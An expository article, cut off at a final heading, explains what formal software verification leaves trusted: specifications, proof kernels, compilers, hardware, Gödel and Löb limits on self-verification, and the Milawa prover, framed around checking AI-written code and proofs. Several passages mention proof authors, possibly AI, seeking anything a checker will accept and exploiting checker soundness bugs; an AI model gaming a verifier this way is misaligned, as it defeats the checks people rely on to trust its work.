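# How verified software projects decide what to trust, and what that teaches about checking AI-written code

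## What a proof about software leaves to be trusted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designers want. Unlike testing, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof covers every possible input. Engineers use formal verification where a failure would have serious consequences, for instance in operating systems, compilers and cryptographic libraries.

Mathematicians normally gain confidence in a proof by reading one another's work. Proofs about programs are too long and dull for that, as Davis observed in the 2009 dissertation *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*. Verification projects therefore use formal proofs, which are lists of formulas. Each formula either is an axiom (a statement the logic accepts without proof) or follows from earlier formulas by a simple rule of inference. Each step is small enough for a computer to check. People or AI systems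 write these proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks them, such as Lean, Isabelle, HOL4 or Rocq (until recently called Coq).

A checked proof shows that a mathematical description of a program satisfies a mathematical statement of what the program should do. People still have to trust that the physical machine runs the program as described, and that the statement matches their purpose, which they usually hold in their heads.

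### One small program, from intention to processor

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the larger of two numbers. No proof can start from that wish. The programmer must first write a specification: the formal statement of what a program must do, against which a proof can show it correct. A first attempt might demand that, for all numbers a and b,

max(a, b) ≥ a and max(a, b) ≥ b.

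A specification for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, is incomplete if it requires only that the result be at least a and at least b, though it looks reasonable. A function that ignores its inputs and always returns the largest number the machine can store meets both conditions, and a proof assistant would rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require that the result equal a or b.

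No checker can find this kind of mistake. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separated two questions. A machine can answer the formal question of whether a file contains a derivation in a given logic. People have to judge informally whether the derived formula means what its author claims, because the intended meaning exists only in their understanding. Pollack pointed out that they need to check only the final statement, its outstanding assumptions and the definitions it depends on. For the function above, that means three short conditions and the meaning of "≥", but for real systems it is much more. Definitions can also be wrong in self-serving ways. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, complained that researchers have often formalised computer security "in a dubious way to favour the desired result".

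With the third condition in place, the programmer writes the code:

max(a, b) = if a ≥ b then a else b

The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the function returns a, which is at least a, at least b because the case assumes it, and equal to one of the inputs. Otherwise b is greater than a, the function returns b, and the same three conditions hold. If the programmer had typed "≤" instead of "≥", the function would return the smaller number and the proof attempt would fail. Verification is meant to catch faults like this one, which are in the code itself.

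A proof catches errors in code only as far as the mathematical description of the code is accurate. Suppose a function picks the larger of two numbers, a and b, by testing whether a − b ≥ 0. This works for whole numbers of unlimited size. But on a machine with 32-bit signed integers, if a is 2,000,000,000 and b is −2,000,000,000, the difference of 4,000,000,000 does not fit and typically wraps round to −294,967,296. The test then fails, and the function returns the smaller number. A survey, Paulson (2017), lists exact arithmetic among the simplifications that a model may contain, and warns that proofs about an unrealistic model will miss some kinds of failure.

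The next link is the proof checker, the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. It is also called the proof kernel, to distinguish it from an operating system's kernel. A checker is sound if it accepts only statements that follow from its logic. A soundness bug lets it accept a false statement, so even the mistyped function with "≤" could come with an approved proof. Such bugs do occur. According to Openwall (2026), Lean's proof kernel and a separately written checker both accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, in July 2026.

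A sound checker can still accept a proof that a wrong program is correct if one of its axioms is false. If someone adds the axiom that a ≥ b for all a and b, they can prove that a function that always returns a satisfies all three conditions. Every step of the proof follows the rules, even though the function is useless. The new axiom also implies 0 ≥ 1, which contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and a contradiction lets one prove any statement, including that any program is correct.

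Everything so far has been about source code, which a processor cannot run until a compiler translates it into machine instructions. If the compiler produces "jump if less" instead of "jump if greater or equal", the theorem about the source code is still true, but the running program returns the smaller number.

The compiled program also relies on a runtime, here meaning the libraries and operating system that supply memory, read inputs and print results. A faulty printing routine could drop a digit from a correct answer. Proof assistants are programs too, so they have the same weakness. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a short piece of nonsense as a checked proof of that theorem. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts parts of text strings, not in the proof kernel, and it affected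 every stable version up to that one.

The processor is the lowest layer that has to be trusted. Paulson recounts that in 1994 an error in the Pentium chip's division circuit forced Intel into a $475 million recall. A comparable error in the comparison circuit would defeat the small function, however good its proof. Well-designed chips also misbehave after power surges, tampering or wear. For this reason, Davis described verification as showing that a program has been written properly, which is necessary for reliability, and declined to make any claim about the machine.

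### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proved claim to hold of the running program. Researchers call it the "trusted computing base", a term from computer security. In *Formal Verification of a Modern Boot Loader*, Constable, Sutton and colleagues (2018) trace the term to the Orange Book, a US Department of Defense standard. They estimate that the trusted base of an ordinary web server could easily run to millions of lines of code, from firmware to the web server itself. "Trusted" here means only that people depend on the component, even though it may be full of errors.

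For the function that returns the larger number, the trusted base contains the specification, the model of the programming language, the logic with its axioms, the proof kernel, the compiler, the runtime and the processor. It does not include the proof or the person or program that wrote it, because a sound kernel rejects a proof that contains a mistake.

Constable and colleagues name two ways to reduce the risk: make the trusted base smaller, or make what remains in it more trustworthy. Both involve choosing where the proof should stop. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, is about proof-carrying code, in which a machine-language program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. Because the proof is about the machine instructions themselves, the compiler no longer has to be trusted, and the software side of the trusted base shrinks to the logic, the definition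 of "safe" and the checker. Other projects replace one trusted component with another. SampCert, a library of privacy software with proofs in Lean, uses a custom program instead of the Lean compiler to extract the code it deploys. Slides from the Lean project therefore count that extractor in the trusted base in place of the compiler.

A project can also write its assumptions down. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* does this for a verified operating-system kernel. Its list includes hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the machine, and the hardware. The seL4 developers also assume a consistent logic and a correct prover, but they think the items on the main list are "much more likely to cause problems". Paulson was similarly unworried by deliberate deception. He imagined a contractor who cuts corners in verifying an operating system and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how formulas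 appear on the screen, and said that designing a proof assistant to guard against such a person smacks of paranoia. Both judgements are sensible when the author of a proof wants a true result, but they are less reassuring when the author is searching for anything the checker will accept.

### Two ways to keep the proof kernel small

Proof assistants are large programs, with many search procedures and shortcuts that save users work. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, a co-creator of the prover NQTHM, that for a long time NQTHM's code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so anyone who wanted to believe those results would have done better to read the proofs than the code. Researchers have found two standard ways to keep bugs in most of a proof assistant's code from doing harm.

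Robin Milner devised one of them in the 1970s to save memory. His first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs, and they filled the memory of a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, carried out each proof step and then discarded it, keeping only the theorem. Because no record of the proof survived, the system needed a way to stop code from declaring a formula to be a theorem without proving it.

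Milner's answer was an abstract data type, a kind of data that other code can use but can create only through a fixed set of operations. In the LCF design the data are theorems, and the operations are the axioms and rules of inference. Paulson gives the rule for "and" as an example. A function named CONJ takes two theorems,

Γ ⟹ φ and Δ ⟹ ψ,

where Γ and Δ are lists of temporary assumptions, and returns a new theorem,

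Γ, Δ ⟹ φ ∧ ψ.

In the proof above, one case assumes a ≥ b. CONJ takes two theorems proved under this assumption, max(a, b) ≥ a and max(a, b) ≥ b, and builds the theorem that both hold. The programming language rejects any attempt to make a theorem in another way.

Users can then write their own proof-search programs, called tactics. A tactic usually works backwards. Given the goal "φ and ψ", it splits the goal in two and later calls CONJ to join the results. A badly written tactic may fail or run forever, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because only the kernel's functions can produce theorems. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes a kernel of about 400 lines with ten rules of inference. This protection depends on the programming language enforcing the abstract type, so users must trust the language too. The design also leaves no record of the proof for a skeptic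 to recheck.

In the other method, the proof assistant stores the complete low-level proof, and a short separate program confirms that each step obeys a rule. If a small program can recheck an assistant's proofs in this way, the assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The checker never has to find a proof, so it needs none of the search procedures. For Paulson, the main attraction is that someone who distrusts the proof entirely can write the checker, and then has to trust only that program and the logic. Rocq works with stored proofs of this kind. The drawback is that formal proofs can be enormous. Paulson cites a computer search in pure mathematics that generated a proof of 200 terabytes.

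The two methods are closer than their advocates sometimes suggest. Harrison notes that an LCF-style system produces and checks a complete proof, though the proof exists only briefly, and that a modest change makes the kernel write it out for others to check. The methods also fail in similar ways. According to a 2026 course page, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a wrong inference function breaks an LCF kernel, a wrong checker breaks the other design, and inconsistent axioms let either one prove false statements. The aim of both is to concentrate trust in code that a person can inspect.

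Pollack pointed out that people tend to forget the display routine when they count the kernel's few lines. The kernel works on an internal data structure, but the reader sees the text that the display routine produces from it. If the routine prints "≥" where the kernel holds "≤", the reader approves a different theorem from the one the kernel checked.

### The self-trust gap

A 400-line kernel is itself a small program, so one might hope to prove it correct using its own proof assistant. The self-trust gap is what remains unproved when a system is used to verify itself, and it has two forms.

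One problem is that a faulty checker may approve a proof of its own correctness. Suppose a programming error makes a checker stop checking after the first million steps of a proof. A proof of the checker's own correctness might well be longer than that, and the checker would then accept it even if the remaining steps were invalid. Davis compared using a checker to verify itself to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" Pollack found the same circularity in verifying the compiler and hardware a checker depends on. That verification justifies trust in the checker only if we already trust the checker that approved it.

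Harrison, who used HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel, gave two replies to the objection that a bug in HOL Light could undermine that proof. First, it would be an odd coincidence if a bug that had never appeared elsewhere affected exactly this proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has quite different internals and is unlikely to share the bug. These are good reasons for confidence, particularly the export, but they rely on evidence from outside HOL Light.

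The other form concerns the logic and would remain even if the software were perfect. A logic is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic that can express a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent logic can, because it proves everything, so a logic with that much arithmetic that proved its own consistency would be inconsistent. A stronger logic may prove the first one consistent, but the stronger logic's own consistency is then open in the same way.

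All of this matters more when an AI writes both the code and the proof, because people may then read neither. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, concludes that the verifier must be separate from the AI that generates the code and have a kernel small enough for people to audit completely.

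## Why a proof system cannot establish its own reliability

Two theorems in mathematical logic, by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, limit how far a proof assistant can narrow the self-trust gap by verifying itself. It cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, but it may still be able to prove that its kernel follows the logic's rules.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let T be a system of axioms and rules, such as the logic of a proof assistant. Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can code each of them as a number. "Number n codes a proof in T of the formula with code m" is then a statement of arithmetic, which a computer can check for any given n and m. Write □φ for the statement that some number codes a proof of φ in T, meaning that φ is provable in T. Write ⊥ for an absurdity such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, which we write as ¬□⊥.

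Gödel's theorem applies if T is consistent, if a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms, and if it contains enough arithmetic for the coding. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* adds three conditions on □:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

Condition 1 holds because T can confirm any actual proof by calculation. Condition 2 reflects the fact that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. Condition 3 is condition 1 turned into a theorem of T. Proving it for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, takes about a dozen pages. The logics of HOL4, Isabelle/HOL, Rocq and Lean all contain this much arithmetic. A system that meets these conditions does not prove ¬□⊥.

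The proof uses a formula G, built so that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. In other words, G is equivalent in T to the statement that T does not prove G. If T proved G, condition 1 would give □G and the equivalence would give ¬□G, which is a contradiction. So a consistent T does not prove G. This argument is elementary enough to carry out inside T itself, where it becomes the theorem

¬□⊥ → ¬□G.

If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which a consistent T cannot do.

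A proof inside T of its own consistency, ¬□⊥, would not be evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves that too. The more serious problem is that weaker systems cannot prove T consistent either. Suppose someone doubts ZFC, the set theory usually taken as the foundation of mathematics, and tries to prove it consistent using only Peano arithmetic. ZFC contains Peano arithmetic, so the proof would also be a proof in ZFC, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless ZFC is inconsistent. Any consistency proof for a logic has to use some assumption that the logic lacks.

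### Löb's theorem

Showing that a proof exists is sometimes much easier than writing it out. A user might therefore want to prove □φ, the statement that φ is provable in T, and conclude φ directly. Inside T, that step needs the theorem □φ → φ. Löb showed in 1955 that T proves □φ → φ only when T already proves φ.

To see why, assume that T proves □φ → φ. The technique that produced G also produces a formula S that is equivalent in T to "if S is provable, then φ". T then proves each of the following:

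1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the construction of S.
2. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 1 with conditions 1 and 2.
3. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 2 with condition 2.
4. □S → □□S, which is condition 3.
5. □S → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → φ, from line 5 and the assumption □φ → φ.
7. S, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □S, from line 7 with condition 1.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument has the same structure as an old puzzle about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we treat that sentence as an ordinary statement, we can prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's version replaces "true" with "provable", which T can express, and the reasoning then yields a theorem instead of a paradox.

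If a proof system T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove □φ → φ for every φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every φ, including false ones. A consistent T proves □φ → φ only for formulas it already proves, where the implication adds nothing. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥ (a contradiction), because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent.

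A program can still act on a proof of □φ, the statement that φ is provable. Milawa, a prover that can replace its own checker, first proves that a new checker accepts only what the old one could prove. It then switches to the new checker, a step that is an operation of the program rather than a theorem of its logic.

### A correct kernel and a consistent logic

One can prove inside higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of both HOL Light and HOL4, that a particular kernel accepts only what the rules of HOL allow. This is a statement about one program and a short list of rules. People often cite Gödel to show that a prover cannot verify itself at all, but Kumar, Arthan and colleagues argue in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* that the objection applies only to proofs of consistency.

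One of the kernel's functions, ASSUME, takes a formula φ and returns the theorem that φ follows from the assumption φ. The rule applies only if φ is a proposition, something that can be true or false, so the code checks φ's type and stops with an error if it is wrong. To verify ASSUME, Kumar and colleagues step through this code and show that whenever it reaches the line that creates a theorem, the rule's condition holds. They do the same for every other kernel function, and none of this work requires HOL to be consistent.

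They also prove that the rules are sound, meaning that in any interpretation that makes the axioms true, called a model, the rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This too can be proved inside HOL, because the proof does not require a model to exist. If the axioms contradicted each other, there would be no models, and the soundness theorem would still hold because there would be nothing to check. Proving consistency requires producing a model, which for full HOL requires the extra assumption.

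The difference matters because past versions of HOL have had bugs of both kinds, as Harrison recounts. Some were in the code. For example, suppose a function takes a truth value x and always returns a fixed value, also named x, of some unspecified type α. The two x's are different variables because their types differ. If the kernel replaces α with the type of truth values without renaming anything, they become the same variable, and the constant function becomes one that returns its input. Trying to prove that the code follows the rules would expose this mistake, but a consistency proof for the logic would not, because the logic itself is fine.

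Other bugs were in the logic. Early versions of HOL let users define a constant by a formula that mentioned a type α, even when α did not appear in the constant's own type. Suppose c is defined as "any two things of type α are equal". Then c is true if α has only one member, but false if α is the type of truth values. Since c is a single constant, users could prove that true equals false. A kernel could implement this rule perfectly, and a proof that it follows its rules would still succeed. The bug would be exposed only by trying to prove that the rules are sound or the logic is consistent, because that proof would fail.

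Even a consistent logic can prove falsehoods about programs. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, by Gödel's theorem, so the enlarged system is also consistent. A program can search through all proofs in Peano arithmetic and stop if it finds a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that this program will stop, but the program will run forever. Proving that the system is consistent or that its kernel is correct would not reveal this error.

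### Proving HOL consistent with outside help

In his 2006 work on HOL Light, Harrison got around Gödel's theorem by using a slightly stronger logic to prove each logic consistent. He used ordinary HOL to prove that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and HOL with one added axiom to prove that ordinary HOL is consistent.

Both proofs build a model out of sets. HOL gives every object a type. The basic types are truth values and "individuals", and for any types A and B there is a type of functions from A to B. Only the axiom of infinity makes the individuals infinite in number. Without it, a set with one member can represent the individuals and a set with two members the truth values, so every function type is also finite. A single infinite set is large enough to contain all of these sets, and full HOL provides one.

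With the axiom of infinity, the set of individuals must be at least as large as ℕ, the set of whole numbers. Function types then require the set of all subsets of ℕ, the set of all subsets of that, and so on, each larger than the last. HOL cannot prove that any one set is big enough to contain the whole series. Harrison's added axiom says that such a set exists. This is a modest assumption, since anyone who accepts ordinary set theory (ZFC) can prove it.

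A proof about the weakened system was still useful because it would catch most of what Harrison worried about. He noted that almost all implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and that such bugs produce contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. But his model of the kernel had gaps. It omitted the rules for definitions, which had caused trouble before, and he had transcribed the kernel's functions from the programming language OCaml into HOL. OCaml at the time also let programs alter text strings in place. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) explains that someone could therefore change what a theorem stated after the kernel had proved it.

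Kumar and colleagues closed several of these gaps. They covered the rules for defining new types and constants, and wrote the kernel as functions in HOL that closely follow HOL Light's code. An automatic tool then translated these functions into CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical definition, and proved for each function that the translated code computes the same results. This is a refinement proof, which shows that an abstract description allows every behaviour of a more detailed program. Together, the proofs show that every theorem the CakeML kernel produces is valid in the set-theoretic meaning of HOL. The kernel later became the core of a complete prover, Candle.

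Harrison added the extra assumption to the logic as an axiom, where any later proof could use it. Kumar and colleagues left the logic unchanged and put the assumption into the theorems themselves, in the form "if there is a membership relation that satisfies the axioms of set theory, then...", so a reader can see exactly which results depend on it. For HOL without infinity, they could remove the condition, because finite sets built up from the empty set satisfy the axioms they needed. For full HOL, the theorem still also assumes that the model contains an infinite set. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that this condition is met.

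### Reflection, and systems that replace themselves

A consistency proof shows only that a logic does not prove ⊥. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted to prove the more useful statement "if φ is provable, then φ" for any φ a user supplies. Using such a theorem to justify a conclusion is called reflection. Löb's theorem forbids this within one system, so they used two copies of HOL and described the inner one mathematically in the outer one.

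Their method builds on the soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of inner HOL. They then need to construct a particular model in which the symbols of φ mean the same as they do in outer HOL, so that if φ is true in the model, φ itself follows. Their software works up from the smallest parts of φ, proving in HOL4 that the inner and outer meanings agree. As with any tactic, a mistake in its roughly 1,800 lines should only make a proof fail.

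The model needs a very large universe of sets. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller sizes by taking all subsets of a set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. This is more than a model of HOL requires, and ZFC, if consistent, does not prove that such a cardinal exists. With this assumption, the software can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" even for a false φ, which then means that inner HOL does not prove φ. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because outer HOL has an assumption that inner HOL lacks.

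Self-replacing systems motivated this work. For example, an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file might accept an update only with a proof that the new version is safe. If every update has to keep the same replacement mechanism, a single reflection principle is enough to verify the system. If updates may change the mechanism, each version must rely on proofs about the next, which may in turn rely on proofs about the one after. Every such step requires the outer logic to assume one more inaccessible cardinal than the inner one, so any fixed number of them eventually runs out.

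Fallenstein and Kumar's answer, which they call model polymorphism, is to count the steps. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any versions it goes on to permit, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) say that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before, with room for HOL's individuals. The system installs v only if someone proves

for every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

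The reflection principle turns the existence of such a proof into the fact that L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v). This step uses up one cardinal, but when the current version installs v, the number of remaining updates also falls by one. The two losses cancel, so the next version can reason in the same way. Verifying the first version for every t still requires assuming L(t) for every t. A much larger "Mahlo" cardinal would guarantee this, and set theorists do study such cardinals, but the assumption goes far beyond what is needed to check an ordinary program.

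The exercise also tested how well theory predicts practical difficulties. Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose announcement, *New paper* (2015), records the worry that theory alone might give a poor idea of where those difficulties lie. The most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, its ability to state one theorem for many types at once. Earlier theoretical work had not made this difficulty obvious.

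### What the consistency of Lean depends on

Lean's logic is a type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof is a member of that type. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that this logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the statement that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, meaning that if either system is consistent, so is the other. Anyone who trusts that this set theory is consistent should therefore accept that Lean's logic is too.

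Equiconsistent systems can still disagree about particular statements. Peano arithmetic and the enlarged system described above, with its false axiom, are equiconsistent, yet only the enlarged system proves that the search for a contradiction will stop. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer match between Lean's type theory and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Any formula of second-order arithmetic, the language for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, has a proof in one exactly when it has a proof in the other. Programs, inputs and outputs can be coded as numbers, so for a great many claims about what software does, Lean's logic proves nothing that the set theory does not.

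The result concerns Lean's logic as defined on paper, so it does not rule out errors like the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, where the proof kernel did not follow that logic.

### What a self-check is worth

Carneiro, who has been building a very small verifier called Metamath Zero since 2019, considers faults in implementations much more worrying than faults in logics, which mathematicians have studied for decades. He grants that bootstrapping, in which a system builds or checks a version of itself, gives much greater assurance than having no correctness proof, but he doubts that self-verification can settle whether a prover is reliable. In *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019), he argues that if prover A proves prover B correct, then "A must be trusted, even if A = B". This is the circularity that Davis and Pollack had described.

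Kumar and colleagues accept the point about their own work, in which HOL4, an unverified prover, checked a kernel simpler than its own. They reply, as Harrison did for HOL Light, that other provers can recheck the exported proofs. Hales defends Harrison's proof similarly. He concedes that using HOL to prove HOL correct has "evident dangers of self-justification", but considers them minimal now that software has translated the proof into two other provers, HOL Zero and HOL4, which rechecked it. The rechecking is strong evidence against a bug peculiar to HOL Light's code, but weaker evidence that the logic is sound, because all three provers use higher-order logic and would share its faults.

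A self-check is still useful without a second prover. If a kernel function has a bug, the claim that the kernel is correct is false, and someone trying to prove it will normally get stuck at that function. The check misses the bug only if the bug also makes the kernel accept the false proof, or if the mathematical model of the code leaves out the faulty part, as Harrison's left out changeable strings. The work can also expose errors in the definition of correctness itself. Kumar and colleagues found several in an existing formal description of HOL's meaning. It had been written for another prover, ProofPower, whose developers had never proved anything about the description.

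In slides for the 2006 work, Harrison described a "robust view" that provers do have bugs, but that these bugs are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture is a counterexample to this view. A self-check offers little protection against an author who would exploit such a bug.

Carneiro's remedy, in *Metamath Zero* (2019), is to make the trusted part small enough to inspect. Many provers keep a small kernel inside a large program, where a memory error elsewhere may corrupt it. *Metamath Zero* instead runs its verifier as a separate process, so the operating system keeps other programs out of its memory. The verifier reads a short, human-readable file of axioms and theorem statements and a second file containing the proofs. People have to trust the verifier, the file of statements, the software that displays it and their own understanding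 of it.

This verifier is eventually meant to check a proof about its own machine code, which would remove the compiler from the trusted base. The proof would use only Peano arithmetic, a much weaker logic than HOL or Lean's. People would have to read, among other things, a description of how the processor behaves. In 2019 the description of the processor's instructions took 1,095 lines, with another 311 for arithmetic and basic data and 237 for program files, input and output. The proof of correctness was still unfinished, but the verifier could already check more than 34,000 proofs in set theory in about a fifth of a second. Carneiro assumed that proof files might come from "a possibly malicious agent on the internet", so he designed the verifier so that no file should be able to make it accept a false proof or overwrite its own memory.

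## Milawa: a small proof checker that approves its own extensions

A very small proof checker accepts only proofs that spell out every primitive step, and for large programs these proofs can become too long to build or store. Milawa, the prover Davis wrote for the 2009 dissertation, starts with such a checker and lets users replace it with more capable ones. Before each replacement, the current checker must accept a proof that the new one is safe.

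Davis modelled Milawa on ACL2, a prover for hardware and software. ACL2 uses a large body of code to find proofs and leaves no formal proof for another program to recheck. Davis's dissertation lists about 40 reasoning errors that ACL2's developers fixed between 1998 and 2009. An LCF-style prover avoids such errors by carrying out every proof in primitive steps. Davis wanted to prove once, in advance, that a prover like ACL2 accepts only theorems, so that it could skip those steps.

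### A checker defined in its own logic

Milawa's logic describes whole numbers, symbols (such as "len") and ordered pairs, from which users build lists. Users define recursive functions on these objects and must prove that each function always finishes. Otherwise someone could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), which contradicts the theorem that no a equals 1 + a. Almost every function in the logic is also a Lisp program, so the same text is both a mathematical definition and runnable code.

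A formal proof can be stored as a nested list, and a proof checker is a function that examines such lists. Davis could therefore define Milawa's first checker, Level 1, inside the logic whose proofs it checks. Each step of a Level 1 proof names a rule, a conclusion and the smaller proofs it relies on, and the checker, which is about 800 lines long, confirms that every step obeys its rule. Milawa's kernel consists of this checker and a command loop that records the axioms, definitions and theorems accepted so far.

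One of the kernel's commands, "switch", replaces the current checker with a new one, N. The kernel obeys only if its list of theorems already contains N's fidelity claim, which is roughly:

for every x, if N accepts x as a proof, then there is a p that Level 1 accepts as a proof of the same conclusion.

If □φ means that φ has a Level 1 proof, the claim becomes

N accepts x → □(conclusion of x).

The kernel constructs this formula itself from N's name, so a user cannot substitute a weaker one. The claim refers to Level 1 even when a later checker is in use, so a Level 2 proof of Level 3's fidelity claim ties Level 3 directly to Level 1. People can rely on that Level 2 proof because its conclusion must also have a Level 1 proof. In *Milawa*, a summary of the project written for a talk, Moore stresses that nobody ever has to generate these Level 1 proofs, because it is enough to know that they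 exist.

### Adding one rule

Suppose we have a proof of "A or B" and want "B or A". Level 1 has no rule for swapping the two halves, but it has these:

- Propositional schema: ¬A ∨ A, for any formula A.
- Cut: from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, conclude B ∨ C.

They give the result in two steps:

1. A ∨ B, which we already have.
2. ¬A ∨ A, by the propositional schema.
3. B ∨ A, by cut from lines 1 and 2, with A in the place of C.

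Level 2 accepts the swap as a single step. Its code only checks that there is exactly one smaller proof, that this proof's conclusion is an "or", and that the new conclusion contains the same halves in the opposite order.

To justify this shortcut, Davis wrote a builder, a function that takes a proof of A ∨ B and returns the longer proof above. Three theorems show that the builder's output has the structure of a proof, that it concludes B ∨ A, and that Level 1 accepts it whenever Level 1 accepts the proof of A ∨ B. Similar theorems cover the other new rules. The fidelity claim then follows by induction. If the conclusions of all the smaller proofs have Level 1 proofs, a builder can turn those proofs into a Level 1 proof of the next conclusion. If the Level 2 code had failed to compare the halves, it would also have accepted B ∨ C. No builder could produce a Level 1 proof of that from a proof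 of A ∨ B, so the attempt to prove the fidelity claim would have failed.

Swapping saves only one step, but other rules save far more. Regrouping (A ∨ B) ∨ C as A ∨ (B ∨ C) takes eight primitive steps, and regrouping it inside a larger formula, P ∨ ((A ∨ B) ∨ C), takes 126. Level 2 adds 26 such rules. The Level 1 proof of Level 2's fidelity includes 4,188 theorems, most of them groundwork about lists, arithmetic and formulas, and fills 1.7 GB. Davis had seriously doubted that anyone could produce such a proof in practice.

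### Why a switch does not conflict with Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent logic from proving □φ → φ for every φ, where □φ means that φ is provable. A fidelity claim is that if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then the old checker accepts some proof of φ. Its conclusion is □φ rather than φ, so it never takes the form □φ → φ. Switching checkers therefore adds no theorems to the logic and only makes some proofs shorter.

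Löb's theorem rules out some extensions. Suppose a user proposed a checker that accepts any Level 1 proof of □φ as a proof of φ. Its fidelity claim would imply □□φ → □φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, applied to □φ, the logic could prove this only if it already proved □φ. If φ is a contradiction, the logic would have to prove its own inconsistency. A logic whose theorems are all true cannot do that, so the kernel would reject the switch.

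Once the kernel has accepted a proof of a new checker's fidelity claim, it switches to that checker. This is safe only if the claim is true, and a consistent logic can still prove false claims. For example, the enlarged system from the previous section, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, proves that it can itself prove everything. It would therefore prove the fidelity claim of a checker that accepts any input, and a kernel like Milawa's built on this system could switch to that checker and then accept 0 = 1. So Milawa needs a logic whose theorems are all true. The dissertation gives an informal argument that Milawa's logic has this property, and a later proof in HOL4 establishes it formally.

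There is also a gap between the mathematical function that the fidelity claim is about and the Lisp program that the computer runs. Whenever the kernel accepts a definition, it creates the matching Lisp program. It also stops users from redefining the kernel's own functions. Some functions in the logic, such as one that picks a proof of φ if any exists, have no useful program, so the kernel gives them one that stops with an error.

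### From Level 1 to a theorem prover

Milawa has eleven levels. Level 3 adds rules for equality and basic functions, and Levels 4 to 7 build up methods for splitting a goal into cases. Levels 8 to 10 add rewriting, which simplifies formulas using equations the user has already proved. Level 11 accepts any sequence of Milawa's proof-search methods as one step, so this last checker is a full theorem prover.

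Davis needed the intermediate levels because a Level 1 proof of the whole prover's fidelity would have been far too large. The table compares proofs, at different levels, of one theorem about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. Size is in millions of the ordered pairs that make up a proof.

| Checker | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | ran out of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
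| Level 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| Level 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| Level 10 | 58 | 8 minutes |
| Level 11 | 27 | under 3 minutes |

Davis first worked out the proof of Milawa's correctness in ACL2 and then repeated it with Milawa's own proof-search methods, before anyone had reason to trust them. The interface for this work also lets users skip proofs and add axioms. None of that affects the result, because the search only has to produce proof files, which the kernel then checks level by level.

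The complete set contains 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 GB. Davis checked it on four computers with several Lisp systems, in case one of them had a fault. The runs that finished took between 19 hours and 13 days. Some Lisp systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. The main programming and proving had taken about two and a half years.

### Jitawa: a Lisp system proved down to machine code

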